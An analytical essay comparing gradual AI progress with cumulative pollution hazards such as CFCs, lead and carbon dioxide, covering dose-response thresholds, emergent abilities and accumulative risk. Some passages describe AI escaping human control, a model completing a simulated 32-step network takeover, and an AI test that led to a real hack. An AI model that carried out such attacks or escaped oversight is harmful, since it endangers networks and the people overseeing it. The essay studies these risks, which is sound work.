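# How Gradual AI Progress Differs from Environmental Pollution as a Hazard

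## What is compared when AI progress is likened to pollution?

Writers who liken artificial intelligence to pollution treat AI progress as a cumulative hazard, a danger that grows through many small additions, none of which is decisive alone. They usually compare it to carbon dioxide, which warms the climate; chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the spray-can propellants and refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer; and lead, which cars running on leaded petrol spread through city air for much of the twentieth century. Harm from all three built up over decades while scientists, companies and governments argued about how bad it was and who should pay to stop it. AI companies likewise release a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and no single release seems to justify halting development.

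The comparison with pollution suits gradual AI progress, in which AI advances over years through many successive systems rather than in one sudden leap. AI researchers also call this "slow takeoff", as opposed to a takeoff that lasts days or weeks. The comparison would not suit a single system that went from harmless to overwhelming in a week. People draw conclusions about policy from the comparison, so it helps to know which features of AI progress are supposed to correspond to which features of air pollution.

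### How a pollutant builds up

Some pollution stops when its source stops. Close a motorway and the noise is gone that minute. A stock pollutant behaves differently: it builds up because people emit it faster than it decays or than anything removes it. One short equation describes the build-up:

dS/dt = E − δS

S is the stock, the amount of the pollutant present at a given moment, and dS/dt is the rate at which it changes. E is emissions, the amount people add each year. The Greek letter δ (delta) is the decay rate, the fraction of the stock that disappears each year, so δS is the amount that disappears each year. The yearly change in the stock is E minus δS.

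In a hypothetical example, factories emit 100 tonnes of a gas a year, the air already holds 3,000 tonnes, and 1% of the stock breaks down annually. The stock grows by 70 tonnes in the first year, because the air gains 100 tonnes and loses 30. If governments halve emissions to 50 tonnes, the stock still grows by 20 tonnes in the first year and keeps growing towards 5,000 tonnes, the level at which annual breakdown equals the 50 tonnes coming in. Even if the factories close altogether, the gas takes about 69 years to fall by half. A policy can therefore cut emissions decades before it substantially reduces the danger.

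The equation simplifies how real substances behave. Carbon dioxide, for example, has no single decay rate, because oceans and plants take up part of it within decades while some of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years. But the equation does capture how slowly pollution levels respond to cuts in emissions, which is what makes delay harmful.

In the phrase "gradual AI progress", "gradual" describes only the stock, the amount of whatever is accumulating. The harm to people depends on the dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the amount of harm. The curve may be a straight line, so that each extra unit does the same damage as the last. Or it may contain a threshold beyond which a small increase in exposure causes a large jump in harm, so harm can still come abruptly when the stock rises smoothly.

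### Setting the two chains side by side

A pollutant passes through several stages before it hurts anyone. The mapping onto AI, with CFCs as the example, looks like this:

| Stage | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people put in | Gas from spray cans and refrigerators (emission) | Computing power, along with better training methods and chips |
| What builds up | Chlorine in the upper atmosphere (concentration) | Capability: what an AI system can do |
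| What reaches people | Extra ultraviolet light on skin and eyes (exposure) | Deployment: systems at work in firms, governments and homes |
| What goes wrong | Skin cancer, cataracts (harm) | Fraud, job loss, cyberattacks and, at the far end, loss of human control |

Each stage is a place to intervene. A government can ban the gas or hand out sunscreen. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a summer 2026 essay by someone who has spent a career in climate work, describes a similar choice for AI. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, who say that most plans for managing advanced AI try to affect which systems companies develop and how those systems spread. Such plans get harder to carry out as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses along with bad ones. The GovAI researchers want societies to work on the last stage too, by adapting so that a given system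 does less damage. The essay likens this to a debate in climate work, where campaigners spent years treating adaptation as surrender and regretted it.

The links in the two chains differ, though. A tonne of CFCs adds a predictable amount to the atmosphere whoever emits it. A second training run identical to the first adds nothing to what AI can do, while a clever change of method may add a good deal for very little computing power. The next link favours AI, because a company can train a system and decide not to release it, whereas gas spreads through the atmosphere once emitted. How reassuring this should be is debatable, since harm can occur before a system is deployed in the ordinary sense. The hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026 came out of an OpenAI test of its own systems.

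### Which part of AI is the pollutant?

People who say "AI is like pollution" rarely say what the S in the equation stands for, and there are at least three candidates.

The counterpart to the pollutant might be AI capability. Research adds to the stock of capability, and very little reduces it, because a working method is hard to forget once people have published it or taken it to a new employer. Capability would then have a decay rate close to zero, which makes AI look worse than carbon dioxide. It is also unclear how to measure capability, since it can't be measured in tonnes as carbon dioxide can.

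AI's counterpart to the stock of pollution might instead be the number of AI systems in use. If a company deploys the same model to ten million customers instead of ten, exposure rises greatly but the model's capability doesn't change. This stock is easier to count, at least for the firms that run the computers. It is also easier to shrink, because the owner of a deployed system can usually switch it off in an afternoon, while nobody has been able to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that quickly.

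The third candidate is society's dependence on AI. It grows when firms let experienced staff go, agencies drop their paper procedures, and students never learn a skill that a machine supplies. Each step is small, and most are sensible on their own. Dependence falls only as fast as people can retrain and rebuild, so it has a low decay rate and a long lag, and of the three candidates it most closely resembles a stock pollutant. Accumulative risk, the risk of catastrophe from many smaller AI harms that together weaken society, also fits most naturally here.

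In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. If everyone observed it, such a pause would almost end additions to the first stock. The second and third would keep growing, perhaps quickly, because companies would still sell the systems they already had. Two people who agree on these facts can therefore disagree about whether a pause would "stop the pollution" if they have different stocks in mind.

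### A by-product and a product

People burn coal for power, and carbon dioxide is a byproduct. AI capability, by contrast, is what developers are trying to make and what customers pay for.

Two of the three standard pollutants, CFCs and lead, were also products, so being made on purpose doesn't by itself set AI apart from pollution. Chemical companies manufactured CFCs deliberately, and refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. The difference is whether people want the product's effects to accumulate. Nobody wanted chlorine in the upper atmosphere or lead in children's blood, but buyers of AI want it to become more capable and will pay for each advance.

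An economist might answer that the harm is still a by-product, which is enough for the comparison to work. A September 2026 column in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, makes this argument. It applies to AI the concept of an externality, a cost that an activity creates and somebody else bears, which the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou developed in the age of factory smoke. AI developers collect the revenue, while other people bear the fraud, the lost jobs and the cyberattacks. That seems right, and it means the usual economic case for regulating polluters also applies to AI developers. The column also points out a difference: anyone could see the smoke, trace it to a chimney and eventually put a price on the damage, whereas the engineers who build advanced AI models cannot always explain why a particular ability has appeared.

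People want AI capability to accumulate, unlike pollution, and this also changes the incentives. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on the game theory of such problems, points out that nobody profits from an overfished sea, so the damage reduces what a country gains by refusing to cooperate. The essay finds the same pattern in climate change. Greater AI capability does not obviously reduce its owner's gains in this way, and may increase them until something goes badly wrong.

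### Two lessons from one record

People draw both a hopeful and a gloomy inference from the history of pollution. The hopeful one is that the world managed the ozone problem, so it can manage AI. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the effects of digital technology, promotes this view most energetically. Its podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) holds up the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, as a guide for AI. The accompanying newsletter, *From Ozone to AI*, presents the ozone story as proof that no technology's path is fixed.

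The Center slightly overstates how quickly countries agreed to act on the ozone hole. In its summary of the episode, it says all 198 parties came together in Montreal within two years of the hole's discovery. But the episode's guest, Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why the hole had opened, told the hosts of Your Undivided Attention that about 25 countries joined at first and that the process was "very incremental".

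Pessimists infer that because the world neglected climate change, it will neglect AI. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the magazine of an American environmental economics institute, calls AI "climate change on steroids", with dangers that are also global and possibly irreversible, but years away instead of decades. It ends with the question of whether AI policy will go the same way as the carbon prices and stronger safety nets that researchers have recommended and Congress has never adopted. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, compares the scale of the two responses. Climate has an intergovernmental scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars, and the response still falls short, while loss of control over AI has a handful of poorly funded safety institutes. The commentator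 Mark Beeson likewise compares leaders' mishandling of climate action with the unchecked rise of AI.

Some people read the climate record more optimistically. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2023) saw the same fifty years as a problem slowly coming under control. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when he was writing, by which time solar power was cheaper than coal. He took this as a reason to be patient, build organisations, win small victories, and be ready when technical solutions appear. So people disagree about the climate history itself, even before they apply it to AI.

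### When a difference counts

In an argument from precedent, we expect a new case to turn out like an earlier one because the two share certain features. This reasoning works only if those features produced the earlier outcome. Likewise, a difference between the cases matters only if it bears on what made the precedent succeed or fail. For example, CFCs are gases and AI is software, but that difference has no bearing on whether governments can sign a treaty.

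Applying the rule requires explaining the precedent, and there are several explanations for the success on ozone. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that links science with diplomacy, credits the clear stakes, the accessible substitutes and the small number of parties involved. In MIT News' *What past environmental success can teach us about solving climate crisis*, Solomon argues that people act when a threat is personal, perceptible and practical to deal with. In *What AI governance can learn from climate*, the author's reply to a reader credits scientists who gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators.

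Which facts about AI matter depends on why the Montreal Protocol succeeded. If the small number of manufacturers was decisive, the prospects for a similar success with AI look good. Solomon recalls perhaps a dozen companies making CFCs, and a similarly small number make the most advanced AI. If substitutes were decisive, the prospects look much worse, since it is hard to say what would substitute for AI. Commenters disagreed along these lines in 2024, under an Effective Altruism Forum post by Tom Dlal celebrating the treaty's anniversary. One called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few plants and easy substitution, and therefore a poor guide to AI. Another replied that a few laboratories, all in one country, also control AI, and that pausing them for a while would not be so hard. The two comments emphasize different causes of the same success. A single case cannot show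 which cause was decisive, because we cannot observe how the treaty would have fared with many more manufacturers.

Solomon was cautious when asked about AI. She said she was no expert on it, then named two conditions that she thought might be missing. First, Americans had turned away from spray cans in the 1970s, before anyone had found the ozone hole, and she doubts that anything would have happened without them. She thinks most people do not yet understand what AI is. Second, the chemical companies came to see that they might gain from a switch, whereas AI companies are thinking about the enormous sums they could make. These conditions are more useful than the episode's headline because they show where the hopeful inference could fail.

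Climate policy has been slow partly because fossil fuels are used in almost everything people make, move and heat, and because oil companies would have very little business left without oil. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a few laboratories and perhaps one or two dozen states that matter, at least for now. If the number of emitters caused the neglect of climate change, the risks of AI need not be neglected in the same way.

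### Newman's list

Newman's essay, from the spring of 2023, is an early attempt to collect all the similarities and differences between climate change and AI, and it is still among the most complete. He first notes that heat waves, drought and rising seas all result from a single factor, the level of greenhouse gases. In his view, misinformation, job loss and a catastrophic robot uprising all similarly result from rising AI capability. Each factor has many causes, such as rice farming and cement for greenhouse gases, and bigger budgets and custom chips for AI capability.

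He thinks the politics are similar too. People first thought of painful remedies (using far less energy, stopping work on advanced models), and milder ones take years of technical work. Because many parties contribute to each problem, governments have to act, including through treaties, and they need agencies with large, skilled staffs. He expects a patchwork of standards, subsidies and rebates, because carbon pricing, the elegant solution, proved so hard to enact. He also expects that mandates will have to back up incentives, since polluters routinely ignore insulation that would save them money, and AI developers may likewise skip cheap precautions.

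His last parallel is the most open to challenge. Every tenth of a degree of warming makes things a bit worse, with no line between fine and disastrous. He thinks most AI harms grow in the same way, with more capability bringing more spam and more automated crime. But he makes "one big exception" for the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point lies, so he concludes that any numerical limit on AI will be as arbitrary as the 2°C target. This exception may undermine the parallel, since it covers the outcome that worries people most.

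Several differences make AI a harder problem than climate change. Anyone can measure global warming, but not AI capability, and AI risk is even harder to measure. Progress on climate is visible in wind farms and new jobs, while progress on AI safety consists of a slightly better understanding of neural networks, or another year without a disaster. Clean energy has begun to beat dirty energy on price, so even people who do not care about the climate switch to it, but Newman doubts that safe AI will ever outcompete unsafe AI that way. He therefore suggests that nuclear weapons control may be the better model. AI will probably also move faster than the climate does. The worst case is human extinction, which allows no recovery and could follow a sudden leap in capability that gives no warning.

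He thinks three differences make AI the easier problem. First, rebuilding the world's energy system costs many trillions of dollars, while AI safety measures cost a trivial amount by comparison. Second, red tape that slows AI gives people more time for safety work, whereas red tape today mostly delays wind farms and power lines. Third, many people who build AI admit the danger, whereas for decades few people in the oil industry did. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak about the risks.

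The last item on the list looks stronger now than when he wrote it. In September 2026, The National reports, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside safety evaluators, common standards and international cooperation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call for more oversight. They may not hold to these statements under competitive pressure, but the oil companies of the 1980s made no comparable ones.

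The cost item looks weaker because Newman adds in a footnote that AI safety is cheap if one ignores the opportunities lost by not rushing ahead. An AI company would regard those opportunities as most of the cost, so the caveat removes a large part of the advantage. The extinction item is also disputed. Newman sees no plausible way for climate change to wipe out humanity. Resources disagrees, citing the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that a small chance of climate catastrophe justifies strong policy by itself. If Weitzman was right, both hazards carry some chance of catastrophe, and they differ in how large that chance is and how soon the catastrophe would arrive.

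Some of Newman's items are also irrelevant, or at least have not been shown to be relevant. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide precisely since 1958, yet emissions rose for decades. Good measurement may be necessary for controlling a hazard, but it is far from sufficient, so we can infer less from AI's lack of it than it first appears.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

Newman groups the differences by whether they make the problem harder or easier. A comparison can also go attribute by attribute, describing first the older hazard and then AI. Biological risk, meaning natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons, is a good model for this approach because its attributes pair clearly with those of AI.

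AI and infectious disease differ in their attack surfaces, the sets of things through which they can do harm. A pathogen has to get into a body. Bodies change slowly and have evolved defences, and medical researchers have studied them for centuries. AI can do harm through computer networks, financial systems, courts, elections and power grids, few of which were designed to withstand it. The means of mitigation also differ. Health services, decades of work on laboratory safety and an international ban on biological weapons help protect against disease, while the corresponding tools for AI are new and largely unproven. Standards differ too, since doctors know which diseases they must report and to whom, while the rules on reporting AI incidents are recent and patchy.

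The pairs differ for different reasons. The first difference comes from the nature of the two hazards and will not go away. The third comes from what legislatures have and have not done, and a single law can narrow it, so it is a weak reason for gloom. Even large differences do not rule out borrowing rules. Computers and bodies have little in common, yet a rule that people must report accidents promptly could be sensible for both.

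Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, applied a grid of this sort to climate change and AI, using eight attributes: scientific certainty, where the harm falls, when it falls, whether it grows in proportion to its cause, how far early choices bind later ones, who is accountable, the capacity to respond, and the cost. He concludes that climate change may be the harder of the two to govern over the long term, a surprising result after Newman's list. His reason is that the interests of different generations conflict more plainly over climate change, since people alive now pay to cut emissions and people not yet born get most of the benefit. If serious harm from AI is only years away, the people who pay for precautions are also protected by them, which should make them more willing to pay. This argument depends on the timing, and it helps little with the extreme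 cases, where Ojanen finds the two problems alike. Climate tipping points and misaligned advanced AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) could both have irreversible results.

### The objection that "AI is different" explains too much

Sceptics of AI risk complain that whatever precedent they cite, they are told AI is different. When they point out that new technologies usually spread slowly, they hear that a superintelligence would find a way round the delays. When they mention earlier predictions of doom that failed, they hear that those concerned lesser machines. They object that people can give a system that doesn't exist yet whatever property their argument needs, and that nothing present systems do can count against a claim about future ones. They add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so confident deductions about a technology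 with no archive should impress us less.

This complaint has considerable merit. People do use "AI is different" to end arguments, and a claim that no observation could weaken should not carry much weight in policy. But the complaint cannot show that AI is the same as earlier technologies. Their history is a decent guide to how fast businesses will adopt a new one, but a poor guide to whether AI could take over most intellectual work, because electricity and television had no mechanism for doing that and AI plausibly has one. Where there is no relevant precedent, people can only reason from mechanisms, and they should do so with some humility.

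Each claimed difference needs its own proof. Someone who says that AI lacks a feature of the ozone case has to show that the feature mattered in that case and give evidence that AI lacks it. Some claims meet that standard easily. Lobbying records and public statements can show whether AI companies resist regulation as oil companies did, though the answer can change from year to year. The claim that safe systems will never be cheaper than unsafe ones is a forecast, but it can eventually be checked against prices. The claim that a sufficiently capable system would escape any control is much harder to check in advance, so it should be presented as an argument with stated premises and not as a known property of AI.

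The same burden falls on people who argue from precedent. Anyone who uses ozone depletion as a precedent for AI has chosen it from a set of pollution problems that also includes leaded petrol, which doctors warned about in the 1920s but which was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021.

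## Would the harm build up gradually or arrive at a threshold?

Many people who worry about AI think it will give less warning than pollution does. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Harm from a pollutant rises with exposure from the start, so minor early harm warns people that worse is coming.
2. Serious harm from AI may stay near zero until systems reach a certain capability, and then jump.
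3. So years of mild experience with a pollutant are a fair guide to its future harm, while years of mild experience with AI are not.

If this is right, governments cannot treat AI as they have treated most cumulative hazards, by tightening the rules as the damage mounts.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) thinks AI "may be less forgiving" than climate change. He compares climate change to a slow takeoff, since temperatures rise by a few degrees over a century. He says a fast takeoff to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be like a rise of 100 degrees in a week. He considers a fast takeoff likely but admits that nobody knows the speed, and he recommends preparing for the worst case.

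His comparison is about time, though. If AI progress is gradual, capability does not jump in a week, so the threshold argument depends on harm jumping while capability grows at its usual pace.

### Three dose-response curves

Dose-response curves differ most in what people experience early on. Between the straight line (a linear curve) and the threshold lies an S-shaped curve, which starts almost flat, climbs steeply, and levels off when there is little left to damage. Toxicologists often write it as

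H = Dⁿ / (Kⁿ + Dⁿ)

where H is the harm as a share of the maximum, D is the dose, K is the dose that does half the maximum harm, and n sets how steep the climb is. As n becomes very large, the S turns into a threshold curve, with no harm below K and full harm above it. Here are the three curves with made-up numbers (K = 70, and n = 8 for the S-shaped one):

| Dose | Linear harm | S-shaped harm | Threshold harm |
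|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 23 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 74 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Suppose a society has experienced doses up to 40 and is heading for 80. On the linear curve, it has already felt half the harm it will feel at 80. On the S-shaped curve, extending a straight line from its experience so far would predict harm of about 2 at that dose, but the true figure is 74. On the threshold curve, it has felt no harm yet and so has nothing to extrapolate from.

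The rise in the S-shaped curve is easier to foresee than it looks, however, if people have sensitive instruments. The harm grows about 250-fold between doses of 20 and 40. It is tiny at both doses, but anyone who could measure it would see that the curve was about to turn upwards.

### Pollution has thresholds too

The ozone hole is the best counterexample to the first premise. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, from roughly 300 Dobson units (a measure of the amount of ozone overhead) to roughly 200. Nobody had expected this, and a year earlier the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 2% to 4% of the world's ozone.

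The basic chemistry in the models behind that estimate was correct. Sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and reacts with another ozone molecule, repeating the cycle thousands of times. At any given time, however, most of the chlorine is bound in two compounds that don't destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The models treated the air as a mixture of gases, in which these compounds release their chlorine slowly, so they predicted a small ozone loss that would grow gradually as CFCs accumulated.

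They left out clouds. During the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds seals off the air over the continent, and in the darkness it cools to about −80°C. Thin clouds of ice and nitric acid then form at heights where the air is normally too dry for any cloud, and on the surface of the cloud particles the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Chlorine gas (Cl₂) accumulates in the dark without doing any damage. When the sun returns in spring, light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which start destroying ozone. The most important cycle requires two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, so doubling their concentration roughly quadruples the rate. Chlorine had been rising smoothly for decades, but the ozone hole became noticeable only after chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed in 1986 that reactions on clouds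 were responsible, and her Antarctic expedition gathered evidence for this explanation.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Its software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as a probable error, since nobody had ever seen a value that low, but it did not discard those readings, as a popular story claims. In 1984 the satellite team noticed many flagged readings over Antarctica each October. They checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, whose figures looked normal but later proved wrong. The British team published before they had resolved the discrepancy. The most important readings looked like errors because everyone judged what was plausible by earlier readings, from the flat part of the curve.

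Other pollutants have thresholds too. Phosphorus from farms and sewage can build up in a shallow lake for years while the water stays clear, because water plants hold down the sediment and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. Beyond a certain level, the algae shade out the plants, and the lake can turn green within a few summers. Climate scientists suspect that ice sheets and coral reefs also have thresholds. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets could begin an unstoppable collapse at around 1.5°C of warming, with wide margins of error. The ice would take centuries or millennia to melt, so the world could cross the threshold without noticing. Newman's contrast between smooth warming and an AI cliff therefore overstates the difference.

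Lead contradicts the premise in a different way, because it does harm even at the lowest doses, where each added microgram does the most damage. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled studies of 1,333 children and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 3.9 IQ points, while the next 10 micrograms were associated with a loss of only 1.9. Hardly anyone noticed this early harm, because parents can't see that a child has lost three IQ points. Doctors recognised lead poisoning by convulsions and stomach pains, and in the 1960s American health officials treated levels below 60 micrograms per decilitre as acceptable, assuming that harm began only when symptoms became obvious.

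So the first premise, that harm from pollution builds up gradually, is false as a general claim. But crossing a pollution threshold can do little harm at first. The ozone hole opened for a couple of months a year over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and governments had time to agree on a treaty before the wider damage grew large. Polar weather, rather than foresight, limited the early harm. If AI differs from pollution here, it is because crossing its first serious threshold might do far more harm.

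### The dispute over emergent abilities

The second premise is that something important about AI stays flat and then jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) provided the first systematic evidence for this. It defined an ability as "emergent" if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On dozens of tasks, performance stayed near random guessing up to some model size, then rose sharply. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could barely do three-digit addition, and Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion to do it.

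The most instructive case is a test called Word in Context, in which a model judges whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing in the main version of the test, and its developers suspected that its basic design or training method was at fault. Google later passed the test with a model three times as large and much the same design. GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of improvement for a permanent limit, which is close to the mistake that delayed the satellite team.

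The following year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit sum only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it scores p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 59%. When they re-marked GPT-3's existing answers by counting wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they set many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing marking schemes. They also made an ability seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

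This resembles the history of lead, with exact-match scoring corresponding to convulsions and digit-by-digit scoring to IQ tests. But Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that they had shown only that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models never have them. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching can hide gradual improvement and that a smoother measure improves earlier, but they added that it did not let them predict when the jump would come.

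Later research has not settled the question. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that counting wrong digits is a poor test of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Their survey describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that jumps on two exam-style benchmarks persisted under continuous measures, and by Sun and Wang, who compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. These two results may not conflict, because comparing models that differ in design and training data would blur a jump that each family shows at a different model size.

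### How steady improvement produces a sudden result

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks, where it is more relevant to harm. If a task has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it, the chance of finishing is p³², where p is the chance of getting each step right.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Length of task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
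| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |

Raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% takes a system from almost always failing the whole task to usually succeeding, though it can look like a mature technology losing its last few errors. The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in which ln(s)/ln(p) is the length of task that a system with per-step accuracy p finishes with probability s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, their paper, uses the formula to argue that short tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

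Both sides of the emergence dispute are partly right in this example. The underlying skill improves smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, so a researcher who tracks success per step could anticipate the jump in finished tasks. But that jump is real if only finished tasks have consequences. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a hospital's network still doesn't control it. Pass-or-fail scoring describes this kind of harm better than partial credit does.

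The threshold also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts has a better-than-even chance that at least one works. At 90% per step, a hundred attempts are almost certain to be enough. So serious harm can begin at a level of capability that would probably produce no successes in a test of ten attempts, provided that failed attempts cost little and do not alert the defenders.

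Success rates on real tasks can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words paired with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in the main experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The formula assumes a constant success rate per step, but the models made more errors once their own mistakes appeared in the conversation. Models that reason before they answer did not have this weakness, and one of them, GPT-5, managed more than 2,100 steps in a separate test, compared with 432 for the next best model. A system that can notice and repair its mistakes will succeed more often than p³², because a single mistake no longer ruins the task.

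### Two sets of scores from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. In its April 2026 evaluation, the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, a little over a third more than the 16 averaged by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack, a complete takeover of the network, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had ever done.

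A success rate of 30% corresponds to about 96% per step, but the simple formula doesn't fit perfectly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps should have finished about one attempt in five. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but the most likely explanation is that a few steps are much harder than the rest. In that case the threshold is sharper than the table shows, because a system that can complete those steps overcomes most of the difficulty at once.

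The other set of scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzles that resemble simple video games and come without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best advanced model scored 0.5% around the test's launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it ran inside software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the game. Broad indices of AI capability rose at about their usual pace over those months.

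The March scores on this test gave little reason to expect September's result. The Institute's range, by contrast, gives credit for each step, so its scores showed models getting further into the network well before one reached the end. Partial credit is therefore a practical form of early warning. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that a jump can also come from the software around a model, which other people can build after the model's release. Neither test measures harm, since one consists of puzzles and the other uses a simulated network with no real company behind it.

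### Predicting a jump before it happens

A threshold would be much less frightening if developers could reliably forecast dangerous abilities. They can already forecast a model's overall error in predicting text well, because it falls smoothly as training increases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports that this kind of forecast fails for individual abilities because some of them appear suddenly.

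*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 paper, examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably with scale. Only some of the other 28 showed sudden breakthroughs. On the rest, results were noisy, had no trend, or got worse as models grew. People who quote the 39% figure as evidence of sudden jumps are reading too much into it, because an ability can be unpredictable without appearing abruptly.

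A 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, explains some of the confusion. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability normally appears, some networks learned it and others failed, with few in between, but the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Toxicologists see the same pattern with poison. A given dose either kills a particular animal or does not, while the fraction killed rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as the dose increases. An AI company typically trains its largest model only once, so it may be able to estimate the odds that an ability will appear without knowing whether it will.

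There has been some progress in predicting when a capability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts, with realistic margins of error, of when a model would form "induction heads", small internal circuits that let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The researchers made the forecasts by watching for a precursor inside the network, much as chemists could have watched for chlorine on cloud particles had they known to look. The forecasts passed a blind test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance. However, an induction head is a very simple mechanism, and nobody knows which precursor to watch for with a capability such as designing a pathogen.

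For abilities like that, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a statistical shortcut, because experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous take months and new models arrive almost weekly. The shortcut uses past experiments to work out how scores on public tests translate into dangerous help, then estimates the danger of a new model from its test scores alone. This seems useful for ranking models quickly. But if all the past experiments come from the flat part of the curve, the formula will predict that the curve stays flat, as the ozone models did. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces a more flexible forecasting method but still describes reliable prediction of specific abilities as a challenge.

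### Gradual harm that ends in collapse

So far this section has considered a threshold in the capability of a single AI system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a path on which the threshold lies in society. On this accumulative path, society weakens "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh contrasts it with decisive risk, in which one extremely capable system causes an abrupt catastrophe. Her example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so.

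Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of earlier jobs. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, nobody believes official announcements, governments cannot cooperate, and regional wars spread.

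Kasirzadeh compares this path to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. The comparison is of limited help on the question of warning, because her accumulative path also ends in a threshold. Fragility builds up gradually, and the harm jumps when a shock exceeds what the weakened system can absorb. There would be plenty of warning signs, such as frauds, blackouts and layoffs, but each would look like a local problem for a different ministry.

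The obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but a weaker one to expect that nobody could rebuild afterwards, and most countries recovered after the pandemic. Her scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, and she says researchers still need to test it with simulations and data.

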